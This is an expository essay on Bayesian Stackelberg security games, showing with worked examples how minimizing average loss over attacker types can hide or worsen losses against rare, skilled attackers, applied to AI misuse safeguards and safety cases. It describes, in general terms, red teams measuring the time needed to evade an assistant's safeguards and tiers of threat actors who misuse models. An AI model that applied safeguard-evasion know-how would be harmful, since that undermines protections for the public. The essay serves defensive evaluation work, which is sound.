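# Why a low average loss over attacker types says little about adaptive attackers

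## Games with several attacker types and what their solutions promise

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few resources to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses where to strike. Game theorists usually treat it as a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed markets in which one firm moves first and a rival responds. In a security game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it before acting. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a model to plan patrols in the late 2000s. More recently, researchers have applied these models to computer networks and AI systems.

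Defenders seldom know who will attack, so they usually list the kinds of attacker that might come, give each kind a probability, and pick the defense with the lowest average loss over the list. This procedure is sensible and has been used in practice. But a developer who wants to know whether a model will hold up against one skilled and persistent attacker may not be able to learn that from the average. To explain why, we start with the game against a single attacker.

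### What a leader gains by committing

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) uses a game with four outcomes. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players move at once. Row a pays the leader one more than row b in either column, so the leader plays a. The follower can work this out and plays c, so the leader earns 1. The pair (a, c) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

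The leader would much prefer the follower to choose column d, but the follower does so only if it expects row b often enough. The leader can therefore commit visibly to a mixed strategy, a random choice that picks row a with probability $q$ and row b with probability $1-q$. The follower then expects $q$ from column c and $1-q$ from column d, so column d is its best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against the leader's strategy, as long as $q$ is at most one half. In column d the leader earns $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$, which grows with $q$, so the leader sets $q$ to one half and earns 2.5.

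The leader keeps this gain only if the commitment is binding. Once the follower has settled on d, the leader would do better to play a every time and get 3. A follower who suspects this returns to c, and the leader gets 1 again.

At one half, the follower is indifferent because both columns give it 0.5. If it chose c, the leader would get 0.5 instead of 2.5. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the standard solution in this literature, removes the ambiguity by assumption. The leader picks its best strategy given how the follower will respond, and the follower plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favor. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that this optimistic rule is there to make the optimum well defined, and that the leader can usually get almost the same result without it. A leader who plays a 49 percent of the time gives the follower a strict reason to choose d and still gets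 2.49. At 49.9 percent it gets 2.499. Without the rule, the leader could always do slightly better by moving closer to 50 percent, so no strategy would be best.

Under the same rule, the leader never does worse by committing than by playing simultaneously, because it could always commit to its own Nash strategy. How much it gains depends on how far the two players' interests overlap. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the standard solutions all give the same payoff, so committing gains the leader nothing. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, gives the example of ticket inspection on a metro, where the fine is the evader's loss and the inspector's reward. Most attackers do not fit the zero-sum model, because they care about the resources an attack takes or about its propaganda value, and the defender may be indifferent to both.

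In a Stackelberg game, the attacker needs to know only the strategy the defender has committed to, while the defender needs to know what the attacker wants in order to predict the attacker's response.

### Several types and one average

In papers of 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to model a player who lacks that knowledge by treating the opponent as a draw from a set of types, each with its own payoffs. The opponent knows its own type, but the defender knows only the probability of each type. Together, these probabilities are called the prior. *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) uses the example of an airport, where the attacker types range from local thieves to committed terrorists.

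Putting types into a Stackelberg game gives a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender solves

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \sum_{t \in T} p(t)\, L\big(x, a_t(x)\big), \qquad a_t(x) \in \arg\max_{a \in A_t} U_t(x, a).$$

Here $x$ is a defense, possibly a mixed strategy, and $X$ is the set of defenses the defender's resources allow. $T$ is the list of attacker types, and $p(t)$ is the prior probability of type $t$. $A_t$ is the set of actions open to type $t$, $U_t(x,a)$ is what that type gains from action $a$ against defense $x$, and $a_t(x)$ is its best response, with ties broken in the defender's favor. $L(x,a)$ is the defender's loss. If the damage from an action depends on the attacker's type, $L$ needs an index $t$ as well. Jain and colleagues write the same objective with the sign reversed, maximizing the sum of the leader's utilities weighted by the probability of each type.

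The defender picks a single $x$ for all attacker types, and each type chooses its own response to it. If the defender could recognize the attacker's type in advance, each type would be a separate game, and the defender would not need to average over types.

The defender has to supply nearly everything in the formula. It must list the attacker types, assign each a probability, and know each type's available actions and goals, as well as the defender's own loss from every combination of defense and attack. The solution is the best $x$ for those inputs. It does not account for a type that the defender left off the list, or an attack that the defender did not think to include in $A_t$.

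In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the prior over attack intensity, the number of targets that an attacker hits at once, rather than over the attacker's goals. They argue that the usual assumption of a fixed attack capacity and a single target rarely holds in practice, because a network intruder can collect compromised machines and strike harder later. The defender weights its utility at each intensity by the probability of that intensity, so the objective has the same form as the one above.

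In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm set out an efficient method for solving these games when there is only one attacker type. For each attacker action, the method finds the strategy that earns the defender the most among those that make that action a best response, and then it keeps the best of these strategies. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. With several types, the method has to run through every combination of one action per type, and ten types with five actions each already give 9,765,625 combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem with several types is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

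In 2008, Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues presented DOBSS, an exact algorithm that solves the whole game as one mixed-integer linear program. It models each type's response separately but uses the same defender strategy against all of them. Jain and colleagues found that DOBSS and the older method could not handle more than 10 types when each player had 20 actions, while their own algorithm handled 50. These limits date from 2011 and later solvers are faster, but such limits encourage defenders to keep the list of types short by putting many different people under one label. The solver then treats everyone under that label as having the same goals and abilities.

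### From airport patrols to a deployed model

Researchers developed much of this for ARMOR, the patrol system at the Los Angeles airport. The airport police can set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and send dog teams through them, but they cannot be everywhere. ARMOR randomizes their schedule by solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Someone who watches the airport for weeks may learn how often each road has a checkpoint and still not know where the police will be on a given morning. The US Federal Air Marshals Service uses a related program, without the Bayesian part, to assign marshals to flights.

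*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites these deployments, and an estimate that security games have saved the US government more than 100 million dollars, as reasons to try the same models on AI. The deployments show that large agencies can run such systems for years. They provide much less evidence about how the schedules would perform against the rarest attacker type on the list, since an attacker of that type may never have appeared.

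For an AI system that a company offers to the public, the defense $x$ is roughly the model as trained, together with the filters on its inputs and outputs and the rules for accounts, such as identity checks, rate limits and bans. A mixed strategy could mean sending a random share of conversations to human reviewers. The loss $L$ has to include the harm an attack does and the burden of the defense, part of which falls on honest users whose requests are refused. The attacker types range from a casual user who tries a trick copied from a forum to a funded team with months to work.

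Real attackers vary this much. The research organization FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cases in which lone actors used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations, and nation states used them for cyberattacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts the users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, into five tiers of technical skill. A Basic actor writes prompts through existing interfaces, an Expert manipulates the model's weights directly, and a Pioneer, in the top tier, "redefines what is thought possible". The tiers would need some changes to fit a model that stays on its developer's servers, because outsiders cannot change its weights. Some definitions are narrower and include a budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*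 (2025) defines a novice partly by having less than 30,000 dollars available.

*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) applies the full Bayesian version to computer networks. A defender places honeypots, which are decoy machines that expose whoever enters them. Attacker types differ in skill, targets and exploits. A highly skilled attacker may have all eight exploits in the model, and an unskilled one only a few cheap ones. The defender starts with a prior over the types and updates it by Bayes' rule as attackers reveal themselves. In the simulations, attack success fell to zero within a few rounds. This is encouraging, but the simulated attackers choose routes through a known network with exploits that the model fixes in advance, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who finds a ninth exploit.

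Kim and colleagues propose security games for three stages in the life of an AI system: auditing the human feedback used in training, dividing scarce reviewers among the areas that need evaluation, and deciding which model should handle which task. Their paper is more a research agenda than a result. One difficulty they name, which bears directly on the average loss, is how to set payoffs and priors so that reviewers go where the tail risk is rather than where errors are most common.

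A model with a single attacker shows how strongly the response can depend on type. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a race for one vulnerability. The defender commits to a rate $m$ at which it finds and fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it, and to a rate $\mu$ at which it repairs the damage afterwards. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort to put into the search. Let $v$ be the value to the attacker of each unit of time with a working exploit, $r$ the discovery rate that one unit of effort buys, and $c_A$ the cost of that unit. The attacker's best response is to stay away entirely when

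$$m\mu \;\geq\; \theta = \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

Below that threshold the attacker searches, and wins the race with probability $1 - \sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$.

Simple arithmetic extends the analysis to two attacker types that face the same defense. Suppose the defender has bought just enough defense to keep the weaker type away, so that $m\mu$ equals that type's $\theta$. Suppose also that the stronger type values the exploit more and searches more efficiently, which makes its $\theta$ a hundred times larger, a factor invented for illustration. The weaker type then never attacks, and the stronger one succeeds with probability $1 - \sqrt{1/100} = 0.9$.

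The airport model fits language models imperfectly in one respect. A patrol planner can list the terminals and roads, but an attacker can send a language model texts of any wording in any sequence, so no developer can write out $A_t$. The developer therefore cannot compute the best response $a_t(x)$ with a linear program, and in practice has to estimate it from the attacks that its own testers found. The model also assumes that attackers observe the defense in a particular way, which may not be true of real attackers.

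### The promise

Write $x^*$ for a solution of the Bayesian game. What the solution guarantees is one inequality:

$$\sum_{t} p(t)\, L\big(x^*, a_t(x^*)\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{t} p(t)\, L\big(x, a_t(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

If the prior and payoffs are right and each attacker type responds as the model predicts, no defense available to the defender has a lower average loss than the solution. But the solution is only optimal among the available defenses, so if all of them are poor, its average loss may still be large.

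The inequality also gives no guarantee about any single type. A small example from *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) illustrates this. A defender has one guard and two targets. The common attacker type appears with probability 0.84 and the rare type with probability 0.16. Their payoffs differ only in that a successful attack on target 2 is worth 1 to the rare type and 0 to the common type.

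There are four ways to assign a target to each type, and so four linear programs to solve. If both types attack target 1, the defender can get at most 0.5. If the common type attacks target 1 and the rare type attacks target 2, the defender can get 0.506. The reverse assignment is impossible, and if both attack target 2, the best result is −0.33. The optimum is therefore 0.506, which the defender reaches by guarding target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 one third of the time.

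Yin and Tambe use the game to demonstrate a faster algorithm and focus on the total. We can also use their payoff tables to calculate how the total divides between the types and how an even split of the guard's time would compare. The figures below are the defender's utilities, so higher is better.

| Share of time at target 1 and target 2 | Against the common type | Against the rare type | Average |
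|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 (the optimum) | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.507 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The optimal plan beats the even split by less than 0.007 on average, but it does five sixths of a point worse against the rare type, turning a gain into a loss. The solver correctly prefers it because it does a sixth of a point better against the common type. At a weight of 0.84, that adds 0.14 to the average, while the loss against the rare type, at a weight of 0.16, subtracts only 0.133. The even split would have the higher average if the prior on the rare type were above one sixth, for example 0.17. The defender cannot tell from the average of 0.507 which of these situations it is in.

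The Bayesian objective doesn't limit the loss against each type, so a defender who wants assurance about every type must require it separately. The objective permits any loss against a given type, however large, as long as that type is improbable enough and losses against the other types are low enough to compensate. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate requirement in a model of conversations with a language model, where each user has a hidden type, benign or malicious. Safety must hold for every malicious type instead of on average over a prior, which is a stricter requirement with its own drawbacks.

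## What a bound on average loss says about a rare, strong attacker

Suppose a developer solves the Bayesian game, or tests its defense against each attacker type and weights the results by the prior, and finds that the expected loss is at most some small number $\eta$. Each type contributes its prior probability times the loss against it, and because losses are nonnegative, no single contribution can exceed $\eta$. The loss against any one type is therefore at most $\eta$ divided by that type's prior probability, which is a useful limit for common types but close to worthless for rare ones.

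### Dividing by the prior

Write $L_t$ for the defender's loss given type $t$ under the chosen defense, and assume that no loss is negative. Then

$$p(t)\,L_t \;\leq\; \sum_{s \in T} p(s)\,L_s \;\leq\; \eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_t \;\leq\; \frac{\eta}{p(t)}.$$

This is the reasoning behind Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, and it holds however the attackers behave. No tighter bound follows from $\eta$ and $p(t)$ alone, because if the defense loses nothing to the other types, the whole average comes from type $t$, and the loss against that type can be as high as $\eta/p(t)$.

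Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, as they do when the loss is the probability that an attack succeeds, and let $\eta$ be 0.05. A type that makes up half of all attackers then succeeds at most 10 percent of the time, and a type that makes up a tenth succeeds at most half the time. The bound is 1 for a type with a prior of 0.05 and 50 for a type with a prior of 0.001, so it rules out no success rate for either. The developer therefore learns something from the bound only about types whose prior is larger than $\eta$. To guarantee from the bound alone that the 0.001 type succeeds at most one time in ten, the developer would need an average loss of 0.0001, which is 500 times lower than $\eta$.

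The bound depends on losses never being negative. If the defender can gain from catching an attacker, as in Yin and Tambe's game with one guard and two targets, gains against the common type can offset losses against the rare one. If the defender can gain at most $g$, the bound becomes $(\eta + g)/p(t) - g$, which is even weaker.

A developer would struggle to infer the loss against a rare type by measuring the loss against the common types and subtracting their contribution from the average, because a small change in the measured loss greatly changes the result. Suppose the average is exactly 0.05 and the common types have a combined prior of 0.999. If the loss against them is 0.0500, the loss against the rare type is 0.05. If it is 0.0495, the loss against the rare type is about 0.55. Measuring a success rate near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about 190,000 independent trials.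 The developer would also need the exact average, which it can hardly know without having tested the rare type.

Merging types doesn't help either. The bound also applies to a group of types, with the group's total prior in the denominator. A developer could label every competent attacker "sophisticated", give the group a prior of 0.1, and correctly conclude that sophisticated attackers succeed at most half the time on average. But if one in a hundred of them belongs to the type with prior 0.001, that type could succeed every time and raise the group's average by no more than 0.01.

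The same problem arises in statistics when one model serves a mixed population. Training usually minimizes average loss, and Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that this does not guarantee a low loss in every subpopulation. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose measuring the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. By a known identity, this equals the average loss over the worst-served $\alpha$ of the population, known in finance as conditional value at risk. When losses are nonnegative, it cannot exceed the overall average divided by $\alpha$, which is the bound above with $\alpha$ in place of $p(t)$. It is often much lower, because it depends on how the losses are distributed.

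Li and colleagues also fix the highest acceptable loss and look for the smallest share $\alpha$ at which every subpopulation of that size or larger has a loss below that limit. They call this share a certificate of robustness. For a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest a share of 5 percent, because the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or older is about that large.

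A developer could compute such a certificate from recorded attacks, and it would be more informative than the average alone, but it would miss much of what matters about a rare attacker. Ten thousand recorded attacks contain about ten from a type with a prior of 0.001, and none from a type that has yet to appear. An attacker can also look for the cases where a defense is weak, whereas patients don't change their age or genes after seeing which patients the model doses badly.

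### Counting harm instead of successes

On a scale from 0 to 1, every successful attack counts the same. One fix is to weight each success by the harm it does. The table below does this with invented inputs for three attacker types that each make one attack. The optimizer is an attacker who searches until it finds a weakness.

| Attacker type | Prior | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected loss it adds | Share of expected loss | Share of successful attacks |
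|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.900 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.1% | 45.5% |
| Skilled | 0.099 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.099 | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| Optimizer | 0.001 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 9.000 | 98.8% | 4.5% |

The expected loss is 9.108. The optimizer accounts for nearly all of it but causes fewer than one in twenty of the successful attacks. Suppose the developer halves the success rate of casual attackers, perhaps by blocking tricks that circulate on forums. The overall attack success rate falls by almost a quarter, from 1.98 percent to 1.53 percent, but expected harm falls by only 0.05 percent.

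Once the sum includes harm, the bound from the last section becomes informative. Dividing 9.108 by 0.001 gives 9,108, close to the optimizer's actual expected harm of 9,000. But the developer gets this accuracy by including the optimizer's probability and harm in the sum, and it knows those two numbers less well than any others in the table. It can test casual attacks thousands of times and measure their success rate to several digits, but it has probably never seen an optimizer, and nobody has observed the harm that one would do.

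An error in either of these two inputs changes the total by almost the same factor. If the optimizer's prior is 0.0001, the expected loss is about 1. If it is 0.01, the expected loss is about 90. A tenfold error in the harm has the same effect. If both estimates may be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected loss could range from about 0.2 to about 900. A developer who reports 9.108 has measured only 0.108 of that loss, and the rest is a guess about the product of two unknown quantities.

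If the developer uses a bounded scale, the rare type can win almost every time without noticeably raising the average. A harm scale makes that type's effect visible, but the average then depends on the type's probability and harm, the two inputs the developer knows least.

The developer could compromise between the scales by capping the harm of any single attack, to keep any one guess from dominating the average, but the choice of cap would then largely determine how much the rare type counts. With a cap of 100, the expected loss in the example falls to 0.198 and the optimizer's share of it falls to 45 percent. With a cap of 1,000, the share would be 89 percent.

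### When the rare type dominates and when it does not

A rare type doesn't always supply most of the expected loss. With two types, weak ($w$) and strong ($s$), the strong one supplies more than half exactly when $p(s)L_s > p(w)L_w$, or

$$\frac{L_s}{L_w} \;>\; \frac{p(w)}{p(s)}.$$

To contribute more to the average loss, a type that is a thousand times rarer has to do more than a thousand times as much damage per attacker, counting both how often it succeeds and how much harm follows. With more than two types, compare the strong type with the average of all the others. In the example above, the other types cause an average loss of 0.108 per attacker and the optimizer causes 9,000, about 83,000 times as much, while being only 999 times rarer. The optimizer would contribute more than all the other types combined until the harm from its success fell from 10,000 to about 120.

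Many ordinary abuses are different, because something limits how much one success can cost. On a metro with random ticket inspection, a passenger who has studied the inspectors' habits for months still costs the operator only one fare per trip. The same may be true of small-scale fraud. Suppose weak attackers make up 99.9 percent of the total, succeed 5 percent of the time and steal 1 unit, while strong ones succeed 90 percent of the time and steal 10. A strong attacker then causes 180 times the expected loss of a weak one, but weak attackers are 999 times as common, so strong attackers account for about 15 percent of the total expected loss. Here a developer does well to work on the common attacks, and the average is a decent guide to its losses.

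The condition can also fail because the defense works. If the strong type stays away because the attack is too expensive, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model above their threshold, $L_s$ is zero and the strong type's prior doesn't matter. A devastating attack that nobody can carry out also adds nothing to the loss. But the developer has to show separately that the strong type is deterred or unable to attack, since a low average loss on a bounded scale is just as compatible with a strong type that succeeds every time.

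A developer therefore needs a rough idea of how much harm one success can do before applying the condition. The possible harm from a stolen password has a fairly clear limit, but the possible harm from help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people does not. In the weapon case, the weak types would have to be extraordinarily numerous to outweigh the strong one.

### How minimizing the average can help the strong attacker

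So far we have treated the defense as fixed. When the defender chooses it to minimize average loss, the loss against the strong type can go up, as a small example shows.

A defender divides one unit of protection between two routes into a system, putting $c$ on route A and $1-c$ on route B. The weak type of attacker knows only an old attack on route A and causes a loss of $1-c$. The strong type looks at both routes and attacks the one with less protection. It also does ten times as much damage, so it causes a loss of 10 times the larger of $c$ and $1-c$.

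Let $p$ be the prior probability of the strong type. The defender never wants to protect route A less than route B, since moving protection to A would then help against both types. For $c$ of at least one half, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)(1-c) + 10\,p\,c \;=\; (1-p) + (11p-1)\,c.$$

If $p$ is below 1/11, the expression falls as $c$ grows, and the best choice is to put everything on route A. If $p$ is above 1/11, it rises with $c$, and the best choice is an even split.

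When $p = 0.05$, an even split gives a loss of 0.5 against the weak type and 5 against the strong type, for an average of 0.725. Putting everything on route A gives a loss of 0 against the weak type and 10 against the strong type, for an average of 0.5. Minimizing the average therefore cuts it by 31 percent but doubles the loss against the strong type. The defender moves protection from the route that only the strong type uses to the route that the weak type uses, because the weak type is nineteen times as common.

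Here the $\eta/p(t)$ bound on the defender's loss against the strong type falls by almost a third while the actual loss doubles. Under the even split, the bound is $0.725/0.05 = 14.5$ and the actual loss is 5. With everything on route A, the bound is $0.5/0.05 = 10$ and the actual loss is also 10. Optimization has removed the slack in the bound, since the weak type no longer contributes any loss and the whole average comes from the strong type.

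Near 1/11, a small error in the prior can change the plan completely. Suppose the defender believes that $p$ is 0.08 when it is actually 0.10. It puts everything on route A, for an expected loss of 1.0 instead of the 0.95 it would get from the even split. The mistake adds only 0.05 to the average loss, but it raises the loss against the strong type from 5 to 10. A defender who checks that its average loss barely changes over a plausible range of priors may therefore believe that its plan is robust, when only its average loss is stable. A defender who planned for the worst type would choose the even split whatever the prior, and would accept a higher average loss to do so.

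The example is exaggerated in that each unit of protection does as much good as the last, which makes the optimum jump from one extreme to the other. In practice, protection usually has diminishing returns. Suppose that an attack on a route with protection $c$ succeeds with probability $e^{-5c}$, and that both types do the same harm. The optimum then shifts gradually instead of jumping. When the strong type has probability 0.05, the best plan puts about 0.79 on route A and the rest on route B. The weak type succeeds 2 percent of the time and the strong type 36 percent, which is more than four times the 8 percent success rate each would have under an even split.

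*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) studies the same tension in counterterrorism by comparing the defense of several sites against chance and against an adversary. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. A defender who faces both threats and minimizes the average loss tends to favor the policy suited to whichever threat has more weight in the prior.

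*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models an attacker who may or may not be strategic. With probability $q$, the attacker sees how the government has distributed its budget and attacks where the expected loss is highest. With probability $1-q$, the attacker picks targets at fixed rates, whatever the government does. The expected loss is therefore $q$ times the loss at the worst target, plus $1-q$ times an average over all targets. The paper applies this model to 47 American urban areas and the $675 million in federal security funding they received in 2004. By one estimate, expected property losses from terrorism ranged from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno.

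Shan and Zhuang then compare two mistakes a government could make: planning as if every attacker were strategic and planning as if none were. Planning for a strategic attacker generally gives the lower expected loss, even when the attacker is considerably more likely to be non-strategic, so preparing for an adaptive attacker need not add much to the average loss. This result depends on their assumption of diminishing returns. In the two-route example, with constant returns and equal harm, the even split would give the lower expected loss only if more than half of the attackers were strong. The government in their model also knows exactly how likely each target is to attract a non-strategic attacker, which few defenders know.

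### What errors in the payoffs do to the solution

The solution also depends on what each attacker type wants, which a defender can only estimate. In *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011), Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe tested how much a defender loses by treating such an estimate as exact.

In their main experiment, a defender with one resource, such as a patrol, protects five targets. For each target, they drew rewards between 6 and 8 and penalties between 2 and 4 at random for both players. They used the attacker's numbers as the centers of uniform or normal distributions of varying width, so the attacker's true payoffs could lie some way from them. At each level of uncertainty, they generated 100 games, ran every method on the same games, and scored the resulting defenses against 100,000 randomly drawn attackers.

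One method took the center of each distribution as the attacker's payoff and solved the game exactly. This represents the common practice of asking experts for a single number. It did very badly, in many cases worse than giving all five targets the same protection, which requires no information about the attacker.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also tried an exact Bayesian method, which draws a few attacker types from the distributions and solves the game for those. It did somewhat better, but the computation grew so fast that they could use no more than seven types. Four approximate methods outperformed the exact method in every condition. Two of them gave up exact optimization to include many more attackers, up to 10,000 in one case. Another used no probabilities, but assumed that the attacker would choose any target within a set distance of the best one and prepared for the worst of those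 choices. This worked about as well as the others when they set the distance correctly and much worse when they didn't, and they found no obvious way to set it in advance.

In larger games, with up to 100 targets and one resource for every five, the single-number method did somewhat better than equal protection but still clearly worse than the approximate methods. The differences in all these games are fractions of a point, on a scale where a protected target is worth about 7 to the defender and an unprotected one about 3, because one patrol for every five targets limits what any method can achieve. The experiments show that a defender who is too sure of its inputs can do badly even by the measure it set out to optimize. They do not measure the loss against a rare, strong type, because the games were randomly generated and the scores are averages over attackers.

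An exact solution can do worse than no information partly because optimal commitments tend to leave the attacker indifferent between several options. In the four-outcome game at the start, the leader broke such a tie by playing row a 49.9 percent of the time instead of half. Suppose the follower values the outcome (b, d) at 0.98 instead of 1. At 49.9 percent, column d gives the follower 0.491 and column c gives it 0.499, so it chooses c, and the leader gets 0.499 instead of 2.499. An error of 2 percent in one payoff reduces the leader's payoff by four fifths. A leader who had played row a 49 percent of the time would still get 2.49.

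This fragility is typical. According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is either a single action or an unstable mixture. A mixture is unstable if the follower has another equally good reply that hurts the leader. Defenders randomize because no single action is good enough, so the unstable case is the one that matters in security.

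The possible damage depends on the game. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies the placement of decoys in computer networks with real, published vulnerabilities. In one of its games, the optimal defense leaves five targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender's payoffs from attacks on them differ by up to 1.3 points. In a second game, it leaves nine such targets, with payoffs between −63.1 and −91.7. The standard solution assumes the attacker breaks these ties in the defender's favor. If the attacker instead picks among the tied targets at random, the defender does about half a point worse than expected in the first game and about seventeen points worse in the second. If the attacker picks the most damaging of the nine targets, the defender does 28.6 points worse than expected.

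Rahman and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker who usually, but not always, picks the better targets. In all 144 of their simulated cases with a wrong model of the attacker, such a plan did 46 to 175 percent better than the standard solution. They also found that the defender did worst against a moderately confused attacker, not a perfectly rational one. So ranking attackers by how well they pursue their own goals may not rank them by how much they harm the defender, unless the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

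### Is expected harm the right thing to minimize?

A decision theorist will object that a defender should minimize expected harm, and so should give little attention to a rare type that contributes little to it. A hospital that spent its whole budget on the rarest disease would save fewer people. And if a rare type contributes a great deal to expected harm, the measure of harm will reflect that.

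This may well be right as an account of what to aim for, and the three-type example supports it. Reducing the optimizer's success rate from 0.9 to 0.8 would lower the expected loss by 1.0, while stopping every casual and skilled attacker would lower it by 0.108. The defender should therefore work on the optimizer, unless it has overstated the product of the optimizer's probability and harm more than ninefold. Expected harm can guide action even when nobody knows the total to within a factor of ten. It is less useful when the options are close, as in the two-route example near a prior of 1/11.

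A developer who minimizes expected harm still can't infer from a low average loss that its model will withstand optimizers. Suppose two models each face optimizers who would do 10,000 units of harm if they succeeded. Optimizers make up 0.1 percent of the first model's attackers and succeed 90 percent of the time. They make up 1 percent of the second model's attackers and succeed 9 percent of the time. The expected loss from optimizers is 9 units in both cases, even though they succeed ten times as often against the first model. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is secure against optimizers needs their success rate. The developer can estimate that rate without a prior over attacker types, provided its testers are as capable as the attackers they imitate.

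The success rate matters even more because a rare type of attacker may still be certain to turn up. If one attacker in a thousand is an optimizer and a service faces 10,000 attackers a year, an average of about ten will be optimizers. At a success rate of 0.9, about nine of those ten will get through.

A defender could also keep the probabilities and give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) does this for games whose payoffs depend on conditions that neither player knows in advance. In the main version of the model, each outcome's weight is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows as the outcome gets worse. Applying such a rule to attacker types would give the optimizer more weight, but the weights would still depend on the same doubtful prior.

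The difference between choosing well and having a guarantee is also central to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which imagines a committee whose members hold different theories. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one of them is correct. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, it may approve a dangerous action because the member with the correct theory is outnumbered. For example, if one of ten members predicts harm with probability 0.9 and the others predict no harm, the average is 0.09, which is below a limit of 0.1. To be certain that the true risk is below the limit, the committee would have to use the highest prediction of any member.

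That would block a great deal, so Bengio and colleagues weigh each theory's plausibility, given its prior and the data. As data accumulate, the true theory's weight tends to grow. But a defender waiting for evidence about a rare attacker may not get any until the first serious attack. Bengio and colleagues' bounds also require the true theory to have some prior weight, so they fail if nobody thought of that theory, much as the defender's average fails for an attacker type missing from its list.

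## Where the probabilities of attacker types come from, and why they shift

A defender needs a prior over attacker types to compute an average loss. There are too few past cases of the most serious AI misuse to estimate the probabilities from data, so most of them have to come from expert judgment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., May 2025) describes how a developer could use such judgments to argue for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer in the paper is imaginary, but the method is specific enough to examine.

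### A safety case that averages over attackers

The developer's AI assistant would, without safeguards, really help someone attempting large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. This is a claim about average loss, as in the Bayesian game, except that the developer compares the average with a fixed limit instead of with other defenses.

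Attackers in this model differ mainly in patience. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year $a$, the damage per success $D$, and the share of novices who will invest each amount of time $t$, written as a density $f(t)$. They also estimate a success curve $p(t)$, the probability that a novice who invests time $t$ succeeds. The yearly risk is then

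$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The integral averages over attacker types, where a type is the time a novice will invest and $f$ is the prior.

Safeguards enter through the success curve. The developer hires skilled testers, known as a red team, to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and records the time $E(r)$ that they spend evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered. A novice who makes $Q$ requests per unit of time would need $r/Q$ to make them all on an unguarded assistant, and now needs $E(r)$ on top of that. So

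$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. The safeguards move the curve to the right, and more novices give up before they get anywhere.

The key result is the uplift, which is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The printed equation for the no-assistant risk uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, which looks like a slip, because Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve, $p_{\text{none}}$, for that case. If the equation were used as printed, the uplift would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one. Since safeguards only slow novices down, the uplift could then never be positive, and every assistant would pass.

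To illustrate the average with invented numbers, suppose 90 percent of novices give up after one month, 9 percent after six months and 1 percent after two years. With an unguarded assistant, each month of work adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The safeguards take every novice three months to get around, after which they have no effect.

| Time invested | Share of novices | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
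|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 24 months | 1% | 24% | 21% |
| Average | | 1.68% | 0.48% |

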